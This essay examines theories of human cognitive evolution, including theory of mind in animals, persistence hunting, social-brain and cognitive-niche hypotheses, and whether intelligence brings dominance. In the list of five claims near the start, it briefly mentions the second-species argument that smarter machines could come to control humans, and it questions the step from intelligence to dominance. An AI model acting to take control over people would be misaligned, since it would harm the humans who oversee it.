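# Did human intelligence evolve to model other minds, and does intelligence bring dominance?

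## The claim and the terms it depends on

Human beings are slow and weak beside many of the animals they eat, and they lack claws and long canine teeth. Yet they hunt the largest land animals, and the survival of most other large species now depends on what people do. A well-known explanation is that humans are intelligent, and above all skilled at working out what another creature is about to do, whether it is prey, a rival or a partner. Many who accept this explanation conclude from it more broadly that the more intelligent party ends up in control.

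On 29 August 1990, four hunters in the central Kalahari were tracking a healthy kudu bull, an antelope that can weigh well over 200 kilograms. Louis Liebenberg, a researcher who went with them, describes the hunt in CyberTracker's *The Kudu Chase* (2022), an extract from one of his books. For two weeks the dry grass had made it hard to get close enough for a bow shot. When the kudu bolted at midday, three of the men decided to run it down, and the fourth, too old to run far, carried the bows and clubs back to camp. A kudu can outsprint any runner, but this one kept stopping in the shade to cool off, and the men, following its tracks at a steady pace, kept arriving before it had rested enough. At times they fanned out, each guessing a different route, so that one of them could take a short cut if the kudu's path curved. Two of the men dropped out. The last, !Nate, sprinted to keep the exhausted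 animal out of the shade and tried to turn it back towards a companion. Liebenberg fell behind and missed the end. !Nate joked to him that the kudu had got away, then said it was not very far off.

Anthropologists call this persistence hunting, which means chasing and tracking an animal until heat or exhaustion stops it. Sweating is part of what made it possible. *Human energy expenditure and thermoregulation during persistence hunting in the Namib* (Hora, Dattatreya and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from six pursuits of oryx, another large antelope. The hunter's core temperature stayed at or below 39 °C while the oryx reached 44 °C. Two pursuits succeeded. The one that caught a healthy animal took two hours, and the hunter ran for only 31% of that time.

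But staying cool doesn't help a hunter who has lost the trail. *Persistence Hunting by Modern Hunter-Gatherers* (Liebenberg, 2006) reports that three or four men set out on the observed hunts, even when some were too old or unfit to finish, which suggests that they contributed something besides running. Imagining oneself in the animal's position may also help. Liebenberg writes that as he followed a kudu's tracks during the 1990 chase, he projected himself "into its situation" until he seemed to feel its movements in his own body.

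The popular story runs such answers together. Becoming Human's *Initial increase in brain size*, a page on an educational website, gets from bigger brains to "the most dominant life-form the planet has ever seen" in one sentence. At least five separate claims lie along the way:

1. Natural selection for modelling other minds enlarged human intelligence. (Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers to survive and reproduce become more common.)
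2. Prey were among the minds that mattered.
3. Coordination between hunters mattered as much as outwitting the prey.
4. These abilities, more than strength, speed or endurance, explain human success.
5. Intelligence therefore brings dominance in general. The second-species argument, on which more intelligent machines could come to control humans as humans control other animals, needs some version of this step.

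Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others. If all the selection for intelligence came from dealing with rivals and allies within the group, and hunters later used the same ability to hunt antelope, then selection for modelling minds did increase intelligence, but prey played no part in it. If intelligence instead grew because it helped with tools or finding food, and people then used it to coordinate, coordination might explain human success without explaining where the intelligence came from. Even if all the claims about the human past are right, the general claim about intelligence and dominance still rests on one species.

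### Theory of mind and behaviour-reading

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. *At the heart of human communication* gives the usual definition, the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The states that matter for hunting and social life are perceptions, wants, knowledge and beliefs, and the purpose of attributing them is to predict what the other creature will do. Mind-modelling means using this ability on any creature, whether partner, rival or prey.

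A behaviour-reader predicts behaviour another way, by learning regularities and applying them without thinking about what goes on in anyone's head. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a rule in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*: a person will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it. The rule will be right most of the time, so a creature that follows it looks very much like one that understands seeing.

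*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee watches someone hide food in a space it shares with a high-ranking one. The low-ranking chimpanzee later prefers to go for the food if the high-ranking one did not see it being hidden. It may reason that its superior does not know about the food, or it may have learned that superiors go after food they were facing when it disappeared and leave other food alone. Both explanations predict the same choice, so we cannot tell from the choice which one is correct.

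To separate the accounts, an experimenter has to remove every outward cue that a learned rule could use. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed letting an animal wear two pairs of goggles, so that it learns which pair is see-through and which is opaque, and then testing what it expects of someone else who wears them. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) followed similar reasoning in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, but used a peephole. Ravens hide food and steal one another's stores. Each bird first learned to look through a peephole into the next room and then fetch the cheese that a person had hidden there. Later, with the windows between the rooms covered, it received food to hide while a loudspeaker in the empty next room played the sounds of another raven.

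When the peephole was open, the ravens finished hiding their food faster and returned to improve the hiding places less often than when they could hear a neighbour but every opening was shut. Their behaviour did not differ significantly from when a real rival could watch through an open window. With no rival present, the birds had no gaze or posture to respond to, and they had never hidden food beside an open peephole. The simplest explanation is that they inferred from their own experience that another bird could see through the hole. Only nine birds took part, and as a group they failed to choose spots out of the peephole's view, so they attributed fairly little to a possible watcher.

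Dogs did worse on a test of the same type. Lonardo and colleagues let dogs discover that one coloured tunnel contained a transparent screen and another an opaque one. The dogs remembered which was which, but they followed a person's gaze no more readily through the tunnel with the transparent screen, and they did not prefer to steal the treat that the opaque screen hid from her. Outside such tests, dogs respond well to open eyes and clear lines of sight, so an animal can evidently achieve a lot by reading behaviour.

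Theory of mind also comes in degrees. Recognizing that a rival can see something is less demanding than recognizing that the rival believes something false. In 2008, the psychologists Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reviewed thirty years of work on Premack and Woodruff's question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They concluded that chimpanzees do under a broad definition, but probably don't under a narrow one that requires understanding false belief.

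CyberTracker's *Persistence Hunting* describes "speculative" tracking, in which the hunter forms a hypothesis about what the animal was doing and uses it to predict where the animal is going. Liebenberg reported projecting himself into the kudu he was hunting, and he was probably modelling its mind. But a hunter who knew only that overheated kudu head for the nearest shade would often have run the same way. The hunt therefore shows that a tracker can model the prey's mind, but not whether he needs to.

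### Why brains against brawn is the wrong contrast

Social-cognitive intelligence covers the abilities people use to understand, predict, deceive, teach and coordinate with others. It differs from reasoning about objects, which covers space, quantity, tools and causes, and from bodily capability, which covers strength, speed, endurance, throwing and natural weapons. People who tell the popular story usually contrast brains with brawn, which groups the first two together.

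Without this distinction, evidence against one candidate is too easily counted as evidence for another. If humans did not beat lions by being stronger, they might have done it with spears and pits rather than by reading minds. Whiten and Erdal (2012), in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, ask how a moderately sized ape could join the specialist hunters of big game. They find the long-standing answer, intelligence and technology, "compelling, yet insufficient", and add cooperation, egalitarianism, theory of mind, language and cumulative culture (techniques that build up over generations beyond anything one person could invent). Whether they are right is a question about the two kinds of thinking, so ruling out strength would not settle it.

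Psychology also gives some reason to separate social reasoning from reasoning about objects. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* cites work suggesting that human infants construe self-moving, goal-directed agents differently from objects. But a hunter constantly mixes the two kinds of reasoning. He reasons about objects when he judges a footprint's age from its crumbled edge, and socially when he teaches a boy to do it.

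The human body is also less limited than the story requires. Smithsonian Magazine's *Long-Distance Running May Have Evolved to Help Humans Chase Prey to Exhaustion* lists abundant sweat glands, bare skin, long legs, arched feet and a high share of the muscle fibres that suit endurance. Humans are poor sprinters but very good at getting rid of heat. Researchers disagree about how much thinking running hunts require. When two critics argued that early members of our genus could not track well enough for such hunts, Lieberman, Bramble and colleagues (2007) replied that the critics had presumed a link between tracking and a mind like that of modern humans.

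### Evolution in outline

The glossary of the American Museum of Natural History's *Human Origins* defines an adaptation as a change in an organism that improves its ability, and that of its offspring, to survive in an environment. Saying that intelligence "evolved to" model minds is shorthand for a process without a goal. The claim is that individuals who modelled minds a little better tended to leave more surviving offspring, who inherited some of the advantage, and that this continued long enough for the ability to grow.

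A trait's current function may differ from the one it had when it arose. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, draws this point from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who distinguished a behaviour's present function from its evolutionary history. People use theory of mind to write novels, but nobody supposes that it evolved for that. Likewise, its use in hunting doesn't show that it evolved for hunting.

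Hominins are members of the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage roughly seven million years ago. For most of the time since, several hominin species lived at once. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) collects measurements of the space inside hominin skulls, the usual stand-in for brain size. In living chimpanzees, this space averages 405 millilitres.

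| Hominin | When it lived | Mean brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
| Dmanisi fossils, Georgia | about 1.9 million years ago | 640 ml |
| *Homo erectus* (Asian skulls) | species from about 2 million years ago | 959 ml |
| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml |
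| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | species from about 300,000 years ago | 1,499 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 ml |

The oldest figure comes from one skull. Brain volume is also only a rough guide to ability. Tattersall and colleagues credit the first stone tools, made before about 2.8 million years ago, to australopiths, the small-brained group that includes *A. afarensis*, and find no matching increase in brain size.

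They describe the later growth as irregular and take this as evidence against a social cause. That seems too quick, since social pressure can also be irregular. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and found that brains grew over time within species, and faster in the more recent ones. They consider this consistent with a feedback loop between brain size and sociality, culture, technology or language. But that list covers both kinds of thinking, so the growth curve alone does not favour the social kind.

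Larger brains did not quickly bring larger populations. At Drimolen in South Africa, *Homo erectus* shared the landscape two million years ago with *Paranthropus robustus*, a heavy-jawed relative whose line later died out. In *New Fossil Confirms a Human Ancestor Appeared 200,000 Years Earlier Than Expected* (Nield, 2026), the archaeologist Jesse Martin says *P. robustus* outnumbered *H. erectus* there by more than ten to one. The fossils are small fragments, and cave deposits do not sample populations evenly. Even so, an observer at the time would have had little reason to expect *Homo* to be the line that survived.

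### Three meanings of dominance

Control over other species is the power to decide whether and how they live, and the popular story is mainly about this power. A species can harm others without controlling them, as rats did when they wiped out island birds.

Ecological dominance is the biologist Richard Alexander's term for the condition of a species whose own members have become its main source of natural selection. A species can control other species without being dominant in this sense. For example, a people might be able to kill any animal in its country and still lose most of its children to disease, so that disease affects who leaves descendants more than neighbours do.

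Social rank is an individual's priority or power within its own group. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* describes wild chimpanzee communities as governed by dominance hierarchies and shifting alliances. A male at the top of such a hierarchy has high rank, but humans decide whether his forest is cut down.

The sentence "The hunters in a foraging band are dominant" is true if it refers to control over other species, at least the animals they hunt, but mostly false if it refers to social rank. Whiten and Erdal surveyed accounts of as many as 24 foraging societies, and the ethnographers repeatedly noted the absence of designated leaders. Band members used ridicule, ostracism or violence against anyone who tried to rise above the rest.

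An argument can switch between the two meanings of "dominant" unnoticed. For example, someone might argue that intelligence made humans dominant, that dominant individuals get their way against those around them, and that intelligent individuals will therefore do the same. Each premise is plausible on its own, but the conclusion does not follow, because "dominant" refers to control over other species in the first premise and to rank in the second. Alexander's term, ecological dominance, can lead to a similar mistake. Evidence that people were one another's worst danger supports ecological dominance, but it does not explain how they overcame lions.

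## Theories of what human intelligence evolved to do

Large brains use a lot of energy and raise the risk of injury at birth and in falls, as Pinker points out in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). A theory of why human intelligence evolved therefore has to include a benefit that outweighed these disadvantages. It also has to explain why hominins gained so much more intelligence than other animals that hunt, live in groups or use tools. Most researchers think several benefits reinforced one another. They disagree about which came first, and about whether our ancestors most needed to understand rivals, partners or prey.

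### Coping with companions

Until the 1960s, the usual view was that technical problems and the search for food had made primates clever. Alison Jolly, who studied ring-tailed lemurs in Madagascar, noticed that lemurs were much worse than monkeys at handling objects but had similar social skills. This suggested that social skill could exist without technical skill and had probably evolved first. According to The Scientist's *Esteemed Primatologist Dies*, she proposed in 1966 that social behaviour had been as important to the development of intelligence as tool making and hunting.

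The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar view from a puzzle about apes. Natural selection should not maintain an ability that burdens an animal and has no use, yet apes in laboratories solve problems far harder than any they seem to face in the wild. In *The social function of intellect* (1976), Humphrey recalls two months of watching gorillas that did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but a researcher who tried it could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to insert it. He had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Humphrey concluded that finding food takes a lot of knowledge but little reasoning, because the young can learn the techniques from their elders.

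Companions are harder to deal with than termites because they react. Humphrey compared social life to chess, in which a player has to consider her possible moves, her opponent's replies and her next moves after those. In a social group, the evidence each member relies on is also ambiguous and keeps changing, partly because of that member's own actions.

In Humphrey's classic social theory, the causal chain starts with learning how to get food. Long childhoods and mixed-age groups let the young acquire these techniques. The same groups bring together individuals who want the same food and mates, and those who outwit the others leave more offspring. Because the competitors all belong to one breeding population, the improvement spreads among them, and the next generation faces cleverer opponents. Humphrey called this a ratchet, and thought it would stop when social disputes took too long to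 settle. To explain why it went furthest in humans, he suggested that technical knowledge became especially useful when our ancestors moved onto the savanna.

Humphrey's main prediction is that species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. He named wolves and orang-utans as possible exceptions, and admitted that there was no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence. He also predicted that if human reasoning developed for use on social partners, people should mistakenly apply it to things that cannot respond. He gives the example of a gambler who keeps betting on red because red has lost repeatedly, as though the wheel must eventually give in. Such errors suggest that social reasoning comes easily to people, but they would occur whether or not social life had caused the brain to grow.

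Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the competitive side of the argument in a 1988 collection, *Machiavellian Intelligence*. According to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, the hypothesis is that selection favoured individuals who could track information about others, including third parties, and use it strategically. Deception was the most striking evidence. Whiten and Erdal cite female chimpanzees whose screams appear to exaggerate the severity of an attack when a chimpanzee that outranks the attacker is near enough to help.

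*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 rhesus macaques, which have a despotic social style, with 40 of the more tolerant Barbary macaques, and found that their theory of mind was similar. This is only one pair of species, but the result gives no support to the idea that competition sharpens social thinking, which would lead one to expect better social thinking in animals from harsher societies. A more direct test would compare individuals within one population. *Linking social attention to reproductive state and future reproduction in female monkeys* states the prediction that, if selection favours social intelligence, individuals with better cognitive skills should survive and reproduce better than their neighbours.

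The anthropologist Robin Dunbar thinks the Machiavellian version leaves out why animals live together. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) point out that an animal gains nothing by staying in a group whose members exploit it. Grazing herds contain plenty of individuals to exploit, but grazing animals have not developed Machiavellian habits or large brains.

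Dunbar's social brain hypothesis begins with predators. Primates are safer in groups, but a group lasts only if its members coordinate. When some want to rest and others still need to feed, one side has to give way, and herds of hoofed animals often drift apart because neither does. Keeping a primate group together takes self-control and carefully maintained relationships, which require a larger brain. The larger brain needs more food, so clever foraging develops to supply it. The hypothesis's distinctive prediction is that brain size should rise steadily with group size across monkeys and apes.

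The theory does not specify how much of this social skill involves theory of mind. A monkey that postpones a meal so as not to lose its companions has to control an impulse, but it does not need any idea of what they are thinking. Even if group life did enlarge primate brains, further argument would be needed to show that selection favoured the ability to model minds.

### Outwitting food

Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that is harmed by losing it. Prey evolve speed, armour and evasive manoeuvres, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore argued in 1987 that humans had found a faster way to compete. A hunter who understands cause and effect can invent a trap within a week, but his prey need many generations to evolve a defence against it. Tooby and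 DeVore called this way of life the "cognitive niche", where "niche" means the role a species occupies among other species.

Pinker argues that because hominins already had grasping hands, walked upright, ate some meat and lived in groups, even a small improvement in reasoning could yield better tools and more food. In his account, better reasoning made cooperation and language more valuable, and these in turn made reasoning more valuable. Knowledge suits this kind of exchange because, unlike food, people can give it to others without losing it.

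Pinker's main illustration is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognize an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They burn pieces of old termite nest, fan the smoke into the burrow, seal the other exits when smoke comes out of them, and put their ears to the ground to find where to dig. Once, after they had dug several empty holes, a man tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow while his companions listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo.

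The hunters reason about smoke, tunnels and sound, and they coordinate with one another. Hardly any of this impressive thinking concerns the armadillo's mind. Pinker includes an understanding of animal psychology among the mental tools of the cognitive niche, alongside intuitive physics and biology, but he does not claim that it mattered more than the others.

Pinker proposes a genetic test of his theory, which predicts that genes that mainly affect intelligence, language or sociality should show signs of selection in the human lineage. Such a finding would count against theories that rely on one large mutation or on culture alone, but Humphrey's and Dunbar's theories predict it too. Evidence from prey would separate the theories better. If humans have an advantage because they invent faster than prey can evolve, that advantage should be greatest against animals that have never met people,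 and Pinker mentions the extinctions of large animals that followed human arrivals.

In 2000, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues proposed another theory based on food, in which skills take decades to acquire. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the theory as follows. Climate shifts in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, pushed early humans from easily gathered foods to nutritious ones that were hard to get. Getting them took memory, problem-solving and learning from others, which favoured bigger brains. A long period of learning is worthwhile only if a long working life follows, so lifespans lengthened too. Food sharing and cooperation developed as part of the same change.

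The theory predicts that foragers keep improving long after they are fully grown, and Kaplan's data fit this. Pinker reports from these data that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more calories than they produce until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays level until 45 and then declines gently until 65.

These figures seem to conflict with the view of Humphrey, who thought foraging was so easy that people could be intellectually lazy. He could reply that the young men are slowly accumulating knowledge, which is how he already saw food-getting, and that a long apprenticeship is not evidence of much creative reasoning. The figures don't show whether that reply is right, or how much of what a hunter learns is about the minds of animals rather than tracks, terrain and weapons.

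Dunbar and Shultz raise a different objection to food-based theories. Most primate species show no inventive foraging and a few show a great deal, while brain size varies gradually across primates. This makes clever foraging a poor explanation of primate brains in general, though it could still have mattered in the one lineage that took up big-game hunting. Both foraging and social skills seem to benefit baboons. Dunbar and Shultz cite a study of six females in which those who had eaten closest to an ideal diet as yearlings lived longer and had more offspring. They also cite studies in which females with more social partners lived longer and had more offspring.

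### Hunting as a joint undertaking

Whiten and Erdal's broader alternative, the socio-cognitive niche, is the closest scholarly version of the popular story. Its five components (cooperation, egalitarianism, theory of mind, language and cultural transmission) together let a hunter-gatherer band act as a single, highly competitive predator.

In their account, the ape ancestors of humans already had simple forms of these abilities, each useful for its own reasons. As large prey became more important, cooperating and sharing brought greater benefits, and the abilities began to strengthen one another. Someone who can tell that a child doesn't know something can teach the child. Women who have been gathering can use language to tell the next day's hunters where they saw game. People who expect a fair share of the meat are more willing to join the hunt. They also have reason to make their intentions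 clear, whereas a chimpanzee among competitors does better to hide its intentions.

Whiten and Erdal also explain how a hierarchical ape could have become egalitarian. As social intelligence grew, ambitious individuals became better at gathering supporters, and everyone else became better at combining against them. Under some conditions, such as small stable bands and large gains from sharing, trying to dominate others eventually did more harm than good to those who tried.

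In this theory, humans mainly read one another's minds, rather than those of their prey as in the popular story. Whiten and Erdal describe the minds of band members as open to each other. They do praise the skill of trackers, but the trackers in their example infer an animal's species, age, injuries and chances of survival, which are facts about its body. The evidence that hunter-gatherers read other people's minds was also limited, since few researchers had studied theory of mind among them. The main study they cite found that Baka children in Africa take other people's false beliefs into account by age five, like children elsewhere.

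They predict that the components should reinforce one another strongly in humans and weakly in apes, and that brain growth should have sped up as the components improved. They acknowledge that direct evidence for the links is hard to find and that they often rely on reasoning instead. Because so many influences run in both directions, the theory fits almost any order of events. But archaeological evidence that hominins had hunted large game successfully for hundreds of thousands of years without sharing food or teaching their young would count strongly against it.

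In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) argue that human cooperation evolved in a particular order, beginning when early humans came to depend on finding food together. They model the situation as a stag hunt, a game in which two players gain most by pursuing large prey together. A hunter chasing a hare sees a stag that he cannot catch alone. To go after it he must give up the hare, and he will go hungry if his partner doesn't join him.

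They suggest that the change began around two million years ago, when a drying climate spread open country and ground-living monkeys competed with early *Homo* for plant food. Large carcasses offered another source of food, but it took several individuals to keep other carnivores away. Those who tolerated others at the carcass did well, while companions avoided or drove off those who tried to keep everything. Later, scavenging turned into active hunting. Individuals then had more to lose, and it became too risky to give up small prey they could catch alone in the mere hope that others would join them in hunting something larger. This favored partners who could communicate and form a joint goal. In a second step, competition between groups extended these skills to whole communities, with shared customs and rules.

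Dependence on partners also gives a selfish reason to help them. Tomasello and colleagues borrow a rule from the biologist Gilbert Roberts, under which helping pays when

*sB* > *C*

Here *C* is the cost of helping, *B* is the benefit, and *s* is the helper's stake in the partner, meaning how much the helper's success depends on having that partner alive and ready to collaborate. Costs and benefits are measured in offspring, and *s* multiplies *B*. If a partner's survival would eventually bring a hunter 1.3 more offspring, saving her gives him a net gain even if it costs him 1.2.

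A joint goal requires a demanding kind of theory of mind. Each partner has to know that the other intends to cooperate, and that the other knows he intends to cooperate too. People hunting a stag together therefore need to model each other's minds far more than the stag's. The theory predicts that young children will share what they have won together and seek a commitment from a partner before giving up something safe, while apes will do neither reliably.

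Living hunter-gatherers do much of their foraging with only loose collaboration, which is a problem for the theory. Tomasello and colleagues answer that modern projectile weapons let one person do what once took a group. That is plausible, but it means that observing today's hunters cannot confirm that joint foraging used to be necessary. Dunbar and Shultz also object to an earlier version of the theory, which treated other primates as basically competitive. They argue that monkey and ape groups are already cooperative defences against predators, so human cooperation would extend something old. They allow, though, that the theory may explain how humans scaled it up.

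### Deceiving prey

Of these theories, only Moser and colleagues' gives the minds of prey a central role. It concerns aggressive mimicry, which means luring prey with false signals such as imitated calls or decoys. For example, a hunter may copy the cry of a young animal to bring its mother within range. Very few animals do this by behaviour alone, but Moser and colleagues searched ethnographic records and found the practice in most hunter-gatherer societies.

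Moser and colleagues accept the first part of Kaplan's account, that a changing climate pushed early humans towards food that was hard to get. In their account, early humans then evolved larger brains and more flexible behaviour, and hunters began to deceive their prey. People later used the same skills on one another, which led to the social manipulation that Byrne and Whiten emphasized. Moser and colleagues suggest that deceiving prey also helped language evolve, since imitating many animal calls requires flexible control of the voice.

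Moser and colleagues put deceiving prey ahead of deceiving companions mainly because lying to companions tends to stop working. The more often group members send false signals, the more selection favours companions who ignore or detect them, so most communication within a species is honest. Prey have fewer encounters with the deceiver to learn from. Moser and colleagues add that hunter-gatherers in a sample of ten societies used disguises mainly for hunting and much less for war.

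If they are right, the luring of prey should be older than elaborate deception among humans. Evidence from apes suggests the opposite. Whiten and Erdal describe experiments in which chimpanzees, offered two pieces of food close to a human competitor, preferred to steal the one they could take unseen or unheard. Moser and colleagues list herons, shrikes, big cats and spiders among the animals that lure prey by behaviour, but no apes. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may therefore have been able to deceive its companions before hominins took up serious hunting. Deceiving prey could still have improved this ability later.

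Spiders of the genus *Portia* catch other spiders by faking vibrations on the prey's webs, but this does not imply that *Portia* needs a large brain. Luring can work through evolved routines or learned rules, so a hunter's success with a decoy does not prove that he is modelling a mind. Moser and colleagues also say they do not know whether humans began luring prey early or late in their evolution, and a late origin would rule luring out as a cause of most brain growth.

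### Control first, intelligence afterwards

Richard Alexander's model largely reverses the popular story that intelligence came first and control over other species followed. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) defend the model most fully in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. They begin with a problem for every other theory, which is that other animals also hunt, live on savannas, live long and endure changing climates. Social theories have the same difficulty because hominin groups were probably no larger than those of other apes. If group size drove the evolution of intelligence, gorillas and chimpanzees would have been under the same pressure.

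Alexander argued that tools, weapons and perhaps fire reduced deaths from predators and hunger, and that populations grew as a result. Other people then became the main obstacle to surviving and reproducing, a condition he called ecological dominance. Individuals needed allies, and coalitions had to keep up with rival coalitions. Success went to those who could foresee what others would do and plan a response. Because only relative ability mattered, no level of skill was ever enough. Greater intelligence also improved people's control of their surroundings, which intensified the competition between them.

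Flinn and colleagues explain why this race could go further than others. Male guppies with bigger, brighter tails attract more females but also more predators, which limits the tails. Cooperative hunting has a limit too, because beyond a fairly small number, each additional hunter adds less. A coalition competing with other coalitions has no such fixed limit, because it can always gain by being larger or better organized than its rivals.

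They reject the idea that hunting produced theory of mind. Language, self-awareness and theory of mind, they write, "do not appear to be adaptations for tracking prey or collecting fruit". They allow that people may have some special mental equipment for understanding hunted species, but think it is slight compared with the abilities people use on one another. They do not test this claim in the passage, but it is plausible. A hunter benefits from knowing what a kudu can see and where it wants to go, but gains nothing from working out what one kudu thinks another intends, as people routinely do with each other. At most, then, hunting might account for the simpler parts of theory of mind.

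If the model is right, control of the environment should have increased before brain size or along with it, and brains and culture should have advanced most in rich, crowded regions, where people compete hardest with each other. If climate had been the cause, the advances should have come in the harshest or most variable regions, and if hunting had been the cause, jumps in brain size should match jumps in hunting technique. Flinn and colleagues think the fossils fit Alexander's model better, but they admit that the first growth in the brains of *Homo* came with a change of diet, as the hunting theories also predict.

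One weakness of the model is how it measures control over the environment. Flinn and colleagues infer this control from smaller jaws and teeth, heavier use of tools and meat, and the spread of hominins out of Africa. But a species might also spread because it was cleverer, so these signs cannot easily show whether control or intelligence came first. They say that the whole model fails if any one component fails, but concede that strong or direct tests are difficult with current data.

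*Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, a later revision of the model, gives it a different starting point. In this version, early hominins lived in small groups that split and merged, and they tolerated and visited neighbouring groups. This helped them forage, defend themselves against predators and spread useful ideas quickly. They could choose their companions, so selection favoured those who were attractive as partners as well as those who could outmanoeuvre rivals. The social race is still the main cause, but cooperation now starts it, which brings Alexander's model closer to Tomasello's.

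Paul Bingham's theory traces human intelligence to the ability to injure others from a distance. Bingham (1999), in *Human uniqueness*, asks how people who are not close relatives came to cooperate on such a scale. Cooperation is vulnerable to cheats who take the benefits and leave the work to others, and punishing a cheat at close quarters is dangerous. Bingham argues that about two million years ago the first members of *Homo* became able to throw and club with enough force and accuracy to kill or injure one another from a substantial distance. Several people could then attack a cheat together, with little risk to each of them. In his account, this made cooperation stable, and language, shared knowledge and greater intelligence developed from that cooperation.

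Flinn and colleagues report that chimpanzees throw things at one another but have never been seen to do so when hunting. This helps Bingham's case, because throwing may then have been used in quarrels before it was used in hunting. His theory also predicts that better weapons should lead to cooperation on a larger scale, including the growth of political units in historical times.

Bingham makes the very strong claim that this kind of enforcement is both necessary and sufficient for extensive cooperation beyond the family. Chimpanzees without weapons already form coalitions that restrain high-ranking individuals, so some enforcement is possible at close quarters. A spear is also as useful to a cheat as to his victims, so the victims have the advantage only if they act together. That requires some of the coordination the theory is meant to explain. Better weapons may have expanded human cooperation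 that had already begun.

If either Alexander or Bingham is right, much of human intelligence evolved because hominins already had power over their surroundings or over one another. The theories compare as follows.

| Theory | What came first | Whose minds mattered | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence (including the Machiavellian version) | Life in complex groups | Rivals and allies | No link across species between social complexity and intelligence |
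| Social brain | Predators that made group life worthwhile | Fellow group members | No steady rise in brain size with group size among monkeys and apes |
| Cognitive niche | Free hands, some meat and group life | Prey and partners, with objects equally important | No extra advantage over prey that had never met humans |
| Foraging skill | A shift to food that was hard to get | No one's in particular | Hunters who reach their peak as soon as they are fully grown |
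| Socio-cognitive niche | Simple ape forms of its components | Mainly partners | Long success at big-game hunting without sharing or teaching |
| Interdependence | Dependence on joint foraging | Partners | Apes that form joint commitments as readily as children |
| Deceiving prey | Hard-to-get food, then luring | Prey, and later people | Luring that began only after most brain growth |
| Ecological dominance | Control of the environment | Human rivals and allies | Large brains well before any gain in control |
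| Killing at a distance | Forceful, accurate throwing and clubbing | Cheats and fellow punishers | Extensive cooperation among non-relatives before such throwing |

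## How explanations of past evolution are tested

Each of the nine theories is based on a believable benefit that greater intelligence would have brought our ancestors. A hominin who could guess where an antelope would run probably ate better, and so did one with loyal friends. But an ability can be beneficial without having evolved because of that benefit. It may have evolved for some other reason and become useful later, or as a side effect of another change.

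### The trouble with plausible stories

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, illustrate the mistake with St Mark's in Venice. Its dome stands on rounded arches, and any dome built this way leaves a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, where two arches meet at right angles. Artists put an evangelist in each of the four spandrels, with a man pouring water below him. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect had made the spaces to hold them.

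The two biologists criticized adaptationism, the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and explaining each one as natural selection's solution to a problem. They agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important cause of evolutionary change. But they complained that biologists accepted other causes in principle, such as chance and the side effects of growth, but hardly ever tested them. When one story about an advantage failed, biologists looked for another. For example, biologists first explained the zigzag edges of some clam shells as reinforcement and later as a sieve.

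In an experiment on mountain bluebirds, a biologist named Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning male attacked the dummy and was aggressive to his mate. The later times, he attacked the dummy less and left his mate almost alone. Barash reasoned that a male risks raising another male's young only if the intruder arrives before laying, so selection had made males jealous at that stage. But the male had already seen the dummy before the later tests, and he may have recognized it. Barash could have checked this by showing the dummy to other males for the first time after laying, but he did not. When another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in that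 species, and concluded that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

A result gives a theory little support if the opposite result would also have been consistent with it. *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (Queller 1995) criticized the way Gould and Lewontin argued, parodying their title and describing their paper as "a rhetorical programme". Still, the bluebird example is hard to answer, and explanations of how human intelligence evolved have the same weakness when nobody says what evidence would count against them.

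By 1998 Lewontin had become more pessimistic. *Can we know the evolution of human cognition?* (2012) quotes his conclusion: "we cannot know. Tough luck." In *Evolution of Mind(s)*, the philosopher Downes sets out Lewontin's argument, which uses language as an example. To establish that selection favoured linguistic ability, researchers have to show that our remote ancestors differed in it, that the differences were heritable, and that the better speakers left more offspring because they spoke better. In other species, biologists can run breeding experiments, compare close relatives and study fossils. But researchers may not breed people, even our closest living relatives are distant, and thinking does not fossilize.

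Lewontin applied the same standard to explanations that call a trait a side effect. In 1966, the biologist George Williams had suggested that advanced mental abilities might be an incidental result of selection for young children who could understand and remember simple spoken instructions, such as a warning about a fire. That explanation also needs evidence, because it makes a claim about who left more offspring in the distant past.

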